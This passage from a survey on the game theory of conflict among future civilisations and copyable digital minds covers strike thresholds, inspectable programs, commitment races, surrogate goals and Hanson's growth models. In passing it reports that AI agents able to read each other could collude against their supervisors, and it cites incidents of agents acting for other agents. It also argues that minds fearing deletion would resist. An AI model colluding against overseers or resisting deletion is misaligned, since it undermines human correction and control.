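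One of Dam's examples favours striking in every respect. A civilisation has found an aggressor that is certain to attack it in every later step of the game. Each attack has a 99% chance of destroying the civilisation, which also faces a 10% risk in each step of being destroyed by something else. If it strikes now, it has a 90% chance of destroying the aggressor. Over the present step and the next two, the civilisation will be alive at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of 0.72 steps from striking.

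Suppose there may also be a powerful party that the civilisation hasn't detected. This party might be about to destroy the aggressor anyway. It might protect the civilisation if the civilisation stays peaceful, but attack it if it strikes. Doing nothing could then be better than striking by as much as 0.9 steps. If *w* is the chance that an undetected party acts, the civilisation can be confident in striking only if 0.72 × (1 − *w*) is at least 0.9 × *w*, which requires *w* to be no higher than about 0.445.

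The threshold falls if the civilisation cares about a longer period:

| Later steps considered | Threshold | Threshold if undetected parties never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls to 0.039 because a protector might be nearly perfect. With a 10% risk in each step, a civilisation lasts only about ten steps on average even without the aggressor, so striking can never gain it more than about 7.3. A protector who removed nearly all risk could keep it alive for all 200 steps, so it could lose far more by driving that protector away. There is little reason to expect such a protector, and without one the threshold stays just below one half.

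Dam proves that when undetected parties might help as well as harm, and might be near enough to reply at once, the threshold is below one half for every course of action, including cooperation. Compared with doing nothing, cooperating with a partner certain to reciprocate has a threshold of 0.459 over sixty later steps. If undetected parties never help, that threshold rises to 0.85, while the threshold for a strike always stays below one half. Cooperating with a known friend can therefore be justified under more uncertainty than striking a known enemy.

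If the chance is above the threshold, some belief about what undetected parties would do favours another course. Striking isn't necessarily a mistake, because the civilisation may have good reasons to reject that belief. Undetected parties can also make striking more attractive. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the civilisation to a weak attacker. A much stronger attacker expects the weak one to get there first, so it goes elsewhere. On average, the civilisation is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it does nothing.

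Dam therefore recommends no course of action. The theorem undermines the dark forest argument when it is deduced from survival and suspicion alone, but it also undermines any equally simple argument that peace is safer. In a galaxy with millions of settlements, the chance that at least one unseen party will act at some point over a long period could easily exceed one half. Anyone deciding whether to strike would then need a view about what unseen parties are like, and none of these models provides one.

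### Relatives instead of aliens

Populations descended from humanity would understand each other more easily than they would understand aliens. They could inherit the same archives and keep records of everything they had told each other since. Their languages would change, but regular contact would provide the context that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think translation requires. A population that received a message meaning "we will not attack" would understand the message but might not believe it.

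Relatives would also know more about each other's aims. If strangers facing the odds in the survival table think that 40% of civilisations would strike no matter what, they all do better to strike. If relatives know from records that only 5% of their group would, the rest do better to wait. This advantage would shrink if contact lapsed, because values could change without anyone else knowing. Recent colonies would therefore have less to fear from each other than branches that had been silent for a million years. But familiarity doesn't guarantee peace, because records might show that a neighbour is dangerous, and relatives may want the same things, as Spolaore and Wacziarg's closely related populations seemed to.

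*Emergent conflict behavior*, a University of California dissertation, simulates many states that bargain as bargaining theory describes. Regions of peace like the one among democracies appeared where groups of states shared information better than their competitors did, which is some evidence that shared information helps keep peace. Related populations that maintained a common archive might form such a region, but this would not protect them from populations outside it.

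Hiding would be much harder for relatives, since the records that help them understand each other would also show where they live. An attacker would know where to aim, but its victims would have a list of suspects, though a long list might be of little use. Dam cites a model by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky in which a defender can't be sure who attacked it. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because the defender is more likely to blame the first one for their attacks.

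Records of past launches could also make the list of neighbours more complete. This matters in Dam's model because an undetected party that is far away can't respond until later. In the example of the known aggressor over six later steps, the threshold for striking rises from 0.398 if an undetected party could respond in the next step to 0.768 if the nearest one would need five steps. A good register of settlements would therefore strengthen the case for striking a neighbour known to be an aggressor, and also reduce the fear of unknown neighbours. But it could not rule out aliens, and it would be least reliable at the edge of settled space, where a ship could found a colony decades before anyone else heard of it.

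## Game theory of digital minds that can be copied and inspected

A group that knew of all its neighbours would still not know what any of them intends to do. Bargaining theory traces many wars to this problem, because groups can bluff about their strength and nobody can hold them to their promises. Humans can't prove their honesty by letting a rival inspect their minds, but a digital mind is software, so it could let a rival read its code or test a copy. Game theorists have worked out how far this could remove the usual causes of war, mostly for two players and under favourable assumptions.

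### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each. Two powers deciding whether to arm against each other could be in the same position.

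In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a solution called a program game. Each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing. If both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all other programs, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. No Leviathan has to punish cheats, because a cheating program immediately loses the other's cooperation.

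The exact-copy program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player wrote it in C++ and the other in Python, the two programs would defect against each other. Populations that separated thousands of years ago would be very unlikely to have identical code.

Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. A 5% chance of stopping at each step ends this chain after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

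Against this program, one that always defects gets a payoff of 4 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.15, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Defecting would do better only if this program's chance of cooperating without looking were above two-thirds.

Other programs cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement. The statement that both programs cooperate meets this condition, because a proof of it would cause both to cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that the proof exists. Oesterheld showed that several proof-based programs and the simulating program all cooperate with one another, so separate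 populations would not need to agree on a design in advance.

Real minds would be much harder to read. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) says that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. It also says that Oesterheld's simulating program works poorly with more than two players, because each simulation can start several others and the process may never end. If 1,000 powers each simulated the other 999, one power's decision would require about a million simulations by the second step.

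*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) solves part of this problem by having all the simulations consult a shared random signal, which makes them all cooperate at the same step without first checking the other program. The process is guaranteed to end, but it can take a long time because it stops only once the signal triggers this cooperation at two steps in a row. If the chance at each step is 5%, that takes about 420 steps on average, and the number of simulations multiplies at every step. Raising the chance would shorten the process but make the programs easier to exploit.

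### Proving strength without revealing a weakness

Letting a rival inspect everything would end bluffing, but it could also show the rival where to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war. The numbers here are invented to fit their example. Countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. B's chance of winning is 20% if its army is weak and 60% if it is strong. A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is strong. As in the earlier example of a rival with unknown costs, A gains more on average by gambling on a low offer. It offers B a share worth 10. A weak B accepts, but a strong B fights.

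B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But B has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would discover which. If A made a sneak attack on the weak point, B would lose 25 and A would gain 5. If A attacked the other place, A would lose 10. A would not risk guessing, so it would attack only after an inspection. A strong B would then end up with 25, compared with the 50 it expects from war without an inspection, so it refuses the inspectors and fights.

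DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. B's program reveals B's strength only to a program that has already committed not to exploit what it learns and to settle on agreed terms. A strong B could then receive 60 and A could keep 40, which is 10 more than each would get from fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs, an outcome that wastes nothing is always a possible equilibrium for any number of players, though the players won't necessarily settle on it.

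Reading B's code could reveal the weak point. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest each side put a copy of itself in a sealed box. The copies read each other's full code but can't act outside the box, and they report only what both sides have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This works without a judge to decide the dispute, but both sides have to trust the box. A side that secretly tampered with it could learn everything about its rival.

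### Hidden code and old proofs

B might show A a peaceful program while a different one controls its weapons. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that players would have trouble proving that the code they share governs their behaviour. A would have to inspect B's machines as well as its code, and make sure that B had no other machines. Neighbours in the same building could share hardware that both had helped to build, but a population in another star system could hide a data centre almost anywhere.

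Someone can also change honest code after it has been inspected. A proof that a program will never attack remains valid as long as nobody changes the program, but evidence that the program is still in charge takes 10 years to arrive from 10 light years away. In that time, minds running a thousand times faster than human brains would have had 10,000 years of experience in which to change their plans, so a neighbour that simulated them from their last transmission would be predicting the behaviour of much earlier minds.

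Even partial inspection may help digital minds cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with programs that received limited information about each other before playing the prisoner's dilemma. When the programs received more information, more cooperation could survive in equilibrium, and more emerged when successful programs replaced less successful ones. But the programs could not tamper with the information their opponents received, and real rivals would try to.

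Duclaux and colleagues see the result partly as a warning, because AI agents that understand each other could collude against the people supervising them. Similarly, two powers that could read each other might ally against a third that could read neither.

### Why they might still fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton asks why highly capable AI systems would fight wars that leave all of them worse off. The causes Clifton considers include bluffing, the inability to make binding promises, and miscoordination, in which peaceful deals exist but the sides commit to incompatible ones. Inspection and binding programs could remove the first two causes, but Clifton gives several reasons why they might not.

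Two of these reasons apply mainly to the period when advanced AI is new. A system might need time to redesign itself so that others could read it, and a rival could use that time to get ahead. Systems might also learn to start a destructive war before they learned to understand each other's code.

The other reason, which could last forever, is that a far-future civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that no summary could capture it, so a rival could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. This difficulty would probably increase with the size of the population, because a trillion minds that make decisions by arguing with each other have no short program that others could inspect to predict what they will decide.

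Partial progress could make matters worse. Clifton warns that if commitments became more credible, some groups might make more threats, and the losses from threats carried out could exceed the losses that better promises prevent.

Some minds might also not see war as a loss. An extremely spiteful mind would accept any damage to itself if its enemy suffered enough, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its enemy forever than accept a settlement other than the one it wanted. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions would still leave less room for a deal. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, any split between 40 and 60 suited both groups. If each group valued a loss to its rival half as much as a gain of its own, the range would shrink to about 47 to 53. Clifton notes that AI training could produce spite if it rewarded systems for beating their opponents rather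 than for doing well.

### Racing to commit

Minds that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, fears that advanced AI systems will each want to commit first, and that two may do so before either sees the other's commitment. They would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each could gain by committing earlier than the others.

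Suppose two groups are dividing 100 units of resources. Each either locks in a demand for 60 or stays flexible, without knowing the other's choice. Two flexible groups get 50 each, and a flexible group facing a demand for 60 accepts 40. If both lock in their demands, they fight and get nothing. Locking in is better if the other group is less than 20% likely to do it. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each locks in a demand 20% of the time, so they fight 4% of the time. If 1,000 groups bargained this way, with each pair bargaining separately, about 20,000 of the roughly 500,000 pairs would go to war.

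Distance gives more opportunity for such mistakes. If two groups are 10 light years apart, the second could lock in its demand nearly 10 years after the first and still not know about the first group's demand. A group could promise to withdraw its demand if it conflicted with another. But a rival that knew of this promise could exploit it by demanding more, as explained in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London.

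Even groups that want only a fair share can end up at war if they disagree about what is fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they calculate that share differently. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

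Suppose two systems are dividing 100 stars, and war would leave both with nothing. The first system always wants more stars, while the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash rule gives 50 stars to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives about 67 to the first and 33 to the second, because each then gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If each has committed itself to the rule that favours it, the first demands about 67 stars and the second demands 50, for a total of about 117.

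Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a serious problem. People rarely start ruinous fights over a threat, but he replies that they can't commit to lifelong revenge by willpower alone, whereas an AI system could do so by editing its code. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claimed that a superintelligence could resist pressure from a rival by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

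Clifton suggests that groups could agree to try a second round of bargaining if their first demands clashed, and a third if that failed. This would work only if both sides had made their first demands conditional in this way.

### Threats and surrogate goals

A threat can succeed even if carrying it out would benefit nobody. Suppose a group can wreck a rival's data centre, which is worth 30 to the rival, at a cost of 2 to itself. The group demands 20 to leave the data centre alone. If the rival believes that the group has bound itself to carry out the threat, it loses less by paying. The rival could instead bind itself never to pay, but this deters the threat only if the group learns of it in time. Otherwise the group carries out the threat and loses 2, while the rival loses 30.

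A "surrogate goal" is meant to make such failures harmless. Clifton describes an AI system whose designers make it treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat to what they value. In the example, the rival would pay as readily to prevent the simulation of clouds as to save its data centre. If simulating clouds costs no more than an attack, the other group can threaten to simulate clouds instead and expect to collect just as much. If 10% of threats are carried out, the surrogate goal eliminates the rival's average loss of 3 from wrecked data centres and leaves its payments to those who threaten it unchanged.

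This fails if the group making the threat wants to destroy the data centre for its own sake. The rival must also respond to the clouds as it would to the real danger, or others will go back to threatening the data centre. Digital minds have an advantage here because they could edit their own motives and let others inspect the result.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how groups bargain that leaves every group at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken:

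| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In this version of Chicken, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never do this without an agreement, because swerving always gives them more. But 8 is the largest total the two can get, so both can gain if they can bind themselves to share it. They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices together. If the first has written "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both have written "dare", they draw lots to decide what happens, and crash only five times in twelve.

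Each payoff in the replacement is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same incentives as before. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the probability that the other driver dares is below one-sixth. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore expect the drivers to play the replacement the same way they would have played the original. Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve can both accept the replacement without first agreeing on who is right.

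War may still happen under such an agreement, but it would do less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two agents negotiating over the values of a successor they will build together. One demands 50% of the influence and the other 80%, and if the talks fail, one of them will trigger a doomsday device. If both have programs that look for a less destructive alternative when their demands clash, they can settle for a struggle for control without the device.

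But a group that expects a failed negotiation to do little damage may start with higher demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects other groups to join such an agreement only if it doesn't encourage higher demands. It also thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Sensible precautions could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. For example, if developers forbade an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed all the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

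### Copies and clans

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by minds copied from human brains. He expects most to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, because employers would favour the most productive. All the copies of one person form a "clan", and he expects clan members to trust each other more than they trust outsiders.

If a trillion minds belonged to 1,000 clans of equal size, and each clan acted as a single agent, there would be about 500,000 pairs of possible enemies, rather than the 5 × 10^23 pairs among individuals. But a war between any two clans would involve two billion minds.

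Peace within a clan depends on why its members cooperate. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes copies that care about their group for its own sake from copies that help each other only because they share a goal. Both kinds may behave identically for a long time, but if their interests came to conflict, the first should keep cooperating and the second should stop. In recent security incidents at OpenAI, some AI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, but Perrault and Wilder think the public evidence can't show which motive the agents had.

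Copies of a digital mind, like any populations that share their values, are allies if they want the same state of the world and rivals if they are selfish. For example, a selfish mind and its new copy may each want their owner to delete the other when memory runs short, even if they agree about everything else.

Similarity could still help selfish copies cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma described above, suppose a mind thinks that its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability *r*. Its expected payoff is 3*r* if it cooperates and 4 − 3*r* if it defects, so by this reasoning cooperating is better whenever *r* is above two-thirds. But under *causal decision theory*, which counts only the effects of a choice, both copies should defect because neither one's choice affects the other's. Perrault and Wilder note that the main decision theories disagree about exactly when a mind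 should cooperate with its copies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that language models cooperate more when told that they are similar.

Copies would also become less similar as they had different experiences. If one copy came to own a power station and the other didn't, they would no longer face the same choice. Copies can make the same mistake at the same time. In a commitment race, two copies that reasoned alike might both commit to demanding 60, unless each realised that the other was about to do the same.

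None of this would prevent rivalry between clans. If members of a clan were completely loyal, an aggressive leader would face little opposition from within. A clan of near-identical copies would also be vulnerable, since an enemy that captured one member could look for weaknesses shared by a billion others. Clans would therefore have strong reasons to keep their code secret, even though showing it might help them make peace.

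### Merging two powers into one

Two powers could try to solve the problem of broken promises by replacing themselves with a single agent whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". The agent could, for example, maximise a weighted sum of the two powers' values.

In the earlier galaxy example, each additional tenth of the galaxy gave the first power half of what it still wanted, while the second valued every star equally. If the successor gave equal weight to both powers' values, it would assign about 28% of the galaxy to the first power's aims and 72% to the second's. The first would score about 86 out of 100 and the second 72, compared with about 50 each from fighting. If the two powers agreed to give the first's values a weight of 70%, the scores would be about 94 and 60.

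Giving the successor a weighted sum of both powers' aims works badly if both powers value every star equally. With weights of 51% and 49%, a star used for the first power's aims always adds more to the total, so the successor would give the second power nothing. With exactly equal weights, the successor would consider every division equally good, including giving everything to one side. These powers should instead write the division of stars into the successor's goal.

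Each power would also have to hand over its weapons and machines to the successor. If one did so while the other secretly kept an army, the merger would become a conquest. They could transfer control in small steps, checking each other as they went, but this would be slow between stars. Once the transfer was complete, no separate power would remain to break the treaty. But if the founders had made a mistake in the successor's goal, they could no longer correct it.

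A merger could also alarm the powers left out of it. Suppose two of three equal powers begin to merge, and the chance of winning a war depends on relative strength. The third has an even chance against either of them today, but would have only a one-in-three chance against both together. In Powell's model of sudden shifts in power, the third would do better to attack one of them now if the other stayed out and the war would permanently destroy no more than a seventh of all resources. The merging powers could remove this motive by offering the third a place in the merger, with a weight that reflected its present strength. With a thousand powers instead of three, they would have to make the same offer to every power strong enough to stop them.

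## Economic and evolutionary models of growth and scarcity

A treaty that divides the stars fairly today may leave one side desperately short of resources in ten thousand years if its population keeps growing. Growth also weakens the argument, made by both Danaher and Ćirković, that settlers surrounded by unclaimed stars have little to fight over. Economists and philosophers have modelled how soon a growing population would use up its territory and what kinds of minds would do well afterwards. Most of the models are Robin Hanson's, and they assume that nobody controls growth.

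### Exponential growth in a limited space

A population that grows at a fixed rate multiplies by the same factor every century. The territory it can reach grows more slowly, because settlers can't travel faster than light. After *t* years they can have spread through a sphere at most *t* light years in radius, and its volume grows with the cube of *t*.

Suppose 10^10 minds, slightly more than the number of people alive today, grow continuously at 1% a year. After 10,000 years, their number has multiplied by about 3 × 10^43. The galaxy has fewer than 10^12 stars, so each star would have to support roughly 3 × 10^41 minds or more. Bostrom's figures imply a limit of about 10^25 per star. The population would reach that limit across the galaxy after about 6,200 years, which is less time than light takes to cross it.

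Slower population growth only postpones crowding. If settlers spread at any steady speed, then *t* years after they set out, their territory is growing at a rate of 3/*t* per year. A population that grows faster than this becomes more crowded.

| Years since expansion began | Yearly growth in territory |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% |

These figures are too high, because the galaxy is a thin disc. Once settlers have reached its upper and lower surfaces, their territory grows only in proportion to the square of time.

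Better technology could let each star support more minds, but probably not without limit. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising. Population growth might then push income down to subsistence, the least people need to stay alive. The prosperity of the last two centuries may be a short break between two long periods of poverty.

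Digital minds could run out of room much sooner. If a computing centre has space for a billion minds, and one mind and its copies double in number every day, they fill it in 30 days. Factories can't build computers as quickly as minds can copy themselves, so the supply of hardware would normally limit population growth, but factories may speed up too. Hanson (2008) notes in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and that the pattern of earlier accelerations suggests it might one day double every two weeks. If hardware and population both doubled that quickly, the growth that took 10,000 years in the first example would take about five and a half years.

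### Copying until wages fall

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson considers a contract lawyer whose mind runs on a computer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't particularly want company, but she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can start work at once because it already has her training. If it has no money, it can borrow enough to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

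The same offer remains attractive to her until wages fall to the lowest level at which she thinks a copy's life is worthwhile. Even if most lawyers refuse to copy themselves, wages fall to what the most willing lawyer will work for, as long as a few accept and nobody stops them. A large share of all contract lawyers then end up as copies of that one person.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage equals the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever extra pay it takes to get two good candidates to compete. For example, if hardware costs $1,000 a year and 10,000 copies share a $1 million training cost, the wage is a little over $1,100. Few humans could live on that. A minimum-wage law could raise it, but employers could then move the work to a place without one.

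Copying might stop while minds were still fairly comfortable, if hardly anyone was willing to create copies who would be worse off. Hanson doubts this limit would hold. Minds willing to work for less would make more copies, the copies would inherit their attitudes, and lenders would look for such minds because they were likely to repay. He expects minds to give up any comfort that doesn't make them more productive in the long run, but not to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that copied itself recklessly would earn too little to keep growing.

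Total wealth would rise even as wages fell. Hanson thinks almost everyone could gain, because anyone who owned land, computers or shares could grow richer without working. Who gains would therefore depend on who owns capital when the copying starts. A human with no savings would lose their wages and get nothing in return unless a government taxed the copies, which in Hanson's scenario would mean taxing the poor to pay people richer than they are.

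### Claims on a shared fund

Poverty among digital minds could cause political conflict even without violence. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that no welfare system could satisfy a population able to grow faster than the budget. If a government paid 8 billion humans $10,000 a year each, and 8 trillion digital minds then gained an equal claim to the same fund, everyone would get about $10 a year. Payments based on need would go mostly to the digital minds, because the same money would sustain them for longer than it would sustain humans.

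If digital minds had equal votes, the digital majority would control taxes and property. Even if they promised to leave human property alone, later generations of digital minds might not feel bound by that promise. Humans who expected this would have the same reason to fight early as the declining side in Powell's model.

Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do very well from a compromise. If humans kept 0.01% of all resources and digital minds had the rest, the digital minds would lose almost nothing. Humans might still get more than 90% of what they could want, because total wealth would be much greater. Shulman and Bostrom think the hard part is making the bargain last, and one of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it.

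Shulman and Bostrom also suggest limiting births. Parents could post a bond large enough to support each new mind, or a government could issue a fixed number of permits. Anyone who copied themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans would accept similar rules if they could produce a baby every few minutes. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that they conflate the claim that one digital mind might benefit from resources more than any human with the claim that digital minds might be more numerous. If numbers alone give no individual a stronger claim to resources, a group can't justify a larger share just by copying itself.

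Birth limits would need frequent inspection. An unregistered mind whose copies doubled every month would have a billion copies after two and a half years, given enough hardware. Inspectors might find it easier to count computers than minds.

Deletion could also cause conflict. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to older minds being deleted, perhaps very often, so that more productive ones can run on the same machines. A mind that feared deletion would have reason to resist. But Hanson expects selection to favour minds that regard the loss of a recent copy much as people view forgetting a party where they drank too much.

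### What competition would favour

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers where such selection could lead. In one scenario, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this is cheaper, until the economy is still productive but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but have given up play, art and all other unprofitable activities. He argues that under some conditions only a singleton could prevent these outcomes, by changing which ways of life succeed.

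Both scenarios are extreme cases of wasteful competition, and neither requires a war. Assadi calls such a result an "evolutionary future", one that competition brings about although almost nobody would have chosen it. Assadi's example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they usually won when the two fought over territory.

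The example shows how growth and war can reinforce each other. Farmers' growing numbers made them need more land and helped them take it. But hunter-gatherers couldn't adopt farming without giving up their way of life, whereas digital minds might copy a rival's technology within hours. Farmers could also use the land they conquered, but a war might leave a star system unusable.

### The race for unclaimed stars

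In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson asks which settlers would lead the expansion through space if it went on long enough. In his model, each colony sends out "seeds", craft with enough equipment to build a new colony from the raw material around another star. The new colony grows and launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that an unclaimed star goes to whoever lands first, because he sees no easy way to enforce property rights against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

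Suppose, with invented numbers, that each colony in one lineage grows for 100 years and then sends 1,000 seeds to stars 10 light years away at half the speed of light, and one seed survives. The lineage advances 10 light years every 120 years. A second lineage does the same, but spends 20 more years at each star making it pleasant to live in. After a million years, the first has advanced about 83,000 light years and the second about 71,000. Others would already have taken the best stars ahead of the second lineage.

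In Hanson's model, the settlers at the front are those with the highest speed, *x*/*T*, where *x* is the distance between one colony and the next and *T* is the time between them. Their speed is limited because an average of at least one seed from each colony has to survive. At the front, the average is exactly one. If two regularly survived, some colonies could launch sooner or aim farther, and their descendants would pull ahead until the average fell back to one.

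Even settlers selected for speed gain by staying at a star while their colony is growing quickly, and they launch only once its growth slows. Hanson also finds that they would be infinitely patient about any investment whose returns kept pace with the front. But they wouldn't save resources for people who stay behind. He compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks untouched, because resources that take a long time to extract are of little use to anyone in a race.

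Thriftier settlers could follow and live on the resources that remained. If a second wave started from the same place and time and travelled 79% as fast, it would cover about half the volume of the first. A population that wanted happy descendants could also race at full speed and build pleasant homes only after every star had an owner. It would then lose only the resources used up in the race.

That could be a great deal, as another invented example shows. Two powers can expand slowly, using up 10% of each star's resources, or quickly, using up 30%. If both choose the same speed, they get 50 stars each, but if only one goes fast it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The resources left to each, measured in stars, are:

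| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Go slowly** | 45 | 18 |
| **Go fast** | 56 | 35 |

Going fast is better for each power whatever its rival does, so two selfish powers both go fast and each ends up with 35 instead of 45. Together they lose a fifth of the territory's original value by racing, even though neither attacks the other.

In 2008 Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants well. Those assumptions include unchanging technology that everyone shares, and seeds that usually have to stop at nearby stars to multiply. If a single craft could cross a million light years without stopping, settlers would have much less reason to strip each star on the way.

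### Dividing territory before the race

The powers in the table would both gain from agreeing to go slowly, or from dividing the stars in advance so that neither could win more by arriving first. Such an agreement would need a way to punish anyone who broke it. In March 1998, Hanson and the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed on a mailing list how enforcers could catch "sooners", settlers who slip ahead of the permitted frontier. Hanson said the resources needed would grow roughly exponentially with the settlers' lead. If they doubled with every light year, for example, catching settlers 10 light years ahead would take about 1,000 times as many resources as catching them at the start.

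Enforcement is easiest while technology at home is still improving. Suppose settlers break the rules and leave at a tenth of the speed of light. Fifty years later, people at home learn to travel twice as fast and send a force that overtakes the settlers 10 light years from home. If technology had stopped improving, the force would travel at the settlers' speed and never catch up.

Hanson thinks settlers would have to coordinate before a large and varied group of them had left. In his 1998 model, settlers who care only about staying at the front don't leave in earnest until growth at home begins to slow. If both claims are right, the race to settle would start at about the time the ability to stop it was disappearing, so an agreement would have to be in force before there was much sign that anyone needed it.

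Dividing space into regions might confine the race to the borders. Dai suggested that each region would concentrate its resources where it faced a rival and might leave its interior almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to build a model to find out.

### Where frontiers meet

Settlers at the leading edge have little reason to fight, because better stars are still available ahead of them. Hanson expects more conflict behind the edge, where later arrivals get poorer stars and are more likely to find that someone has already landed. They respond by devoting more resources to observation, manoeuvring, weapons and defence, and may fight over stars that others have only just occupied.

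Hanson's 2008 model assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. Whether this is true depends on physics. Hanson allows that attackers might have enough resources to destroy a colony from far away even if they could not invade it. The colony would then still be in danger, although attackers could not hope to plunder it.

He didn't model what happens when the expansion meets another that started elsewhere. If the two started at the same time and advance at the same speed, they meet halfway. If one is 10% faster, it gets about 52% of the distance between them, which gives colonists on both sides a reason to speed up long before they meet. Once they meet, neither side has unclaimed stars ahead, and their newest and weakest colonies are next to each other.

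If Hanson's assumption about defence holds, the fighting might not spread far. Suppose a colony needs 100 years to build up its defences and the frontier advances at 8% of the speed of light. Only colonies within about 8 light years of the border would be easy to take. In a civilisation with a radius of 10,000 light years, this border zone would contain about a quarter of 1% of the territory, even with rivals on every side. A war over it could kill enormous numbers of people and still not count as a large-scale conflict. This limit would not hold if a weapon could destroy established colonies.

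Settlers who had spent a million years racing to expand might also find it hard to stop. Traits that kept their ancestors at the front, such as a willingness to accept huge losses, would be of little use once there was no new territory left, and would be dangerous to their new neighbours.

### Whether scarcity leads to war

Suppose two groups of 100 digital minds each own 100 machines, one for each mind. If they fought an evenly matched war that destroyed 20 machines and left the rest to the winner, each group could expect to end up with 90 machines on average, 10 fewer than it started with. Victory would also relieve the winners' poverty only briefly. They would have 180 machines for 100 minds, and if they doubled in number every day, they would fill the spare machines in less than a day.

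This removes the hope of a more comfortable life as a motive for war, but the winners' lineage would still have 180 members instead of 100, and selection favours minds that care about the size of their lineage. Such minds might still prefer peace. Hanson expects selection to make minds roughly risk-neutral in the long run, so that they value each additional unit of wealth about as much as the last. Powers that value stars this way do better to divide them than to fight, as in the earlier galaxy example.

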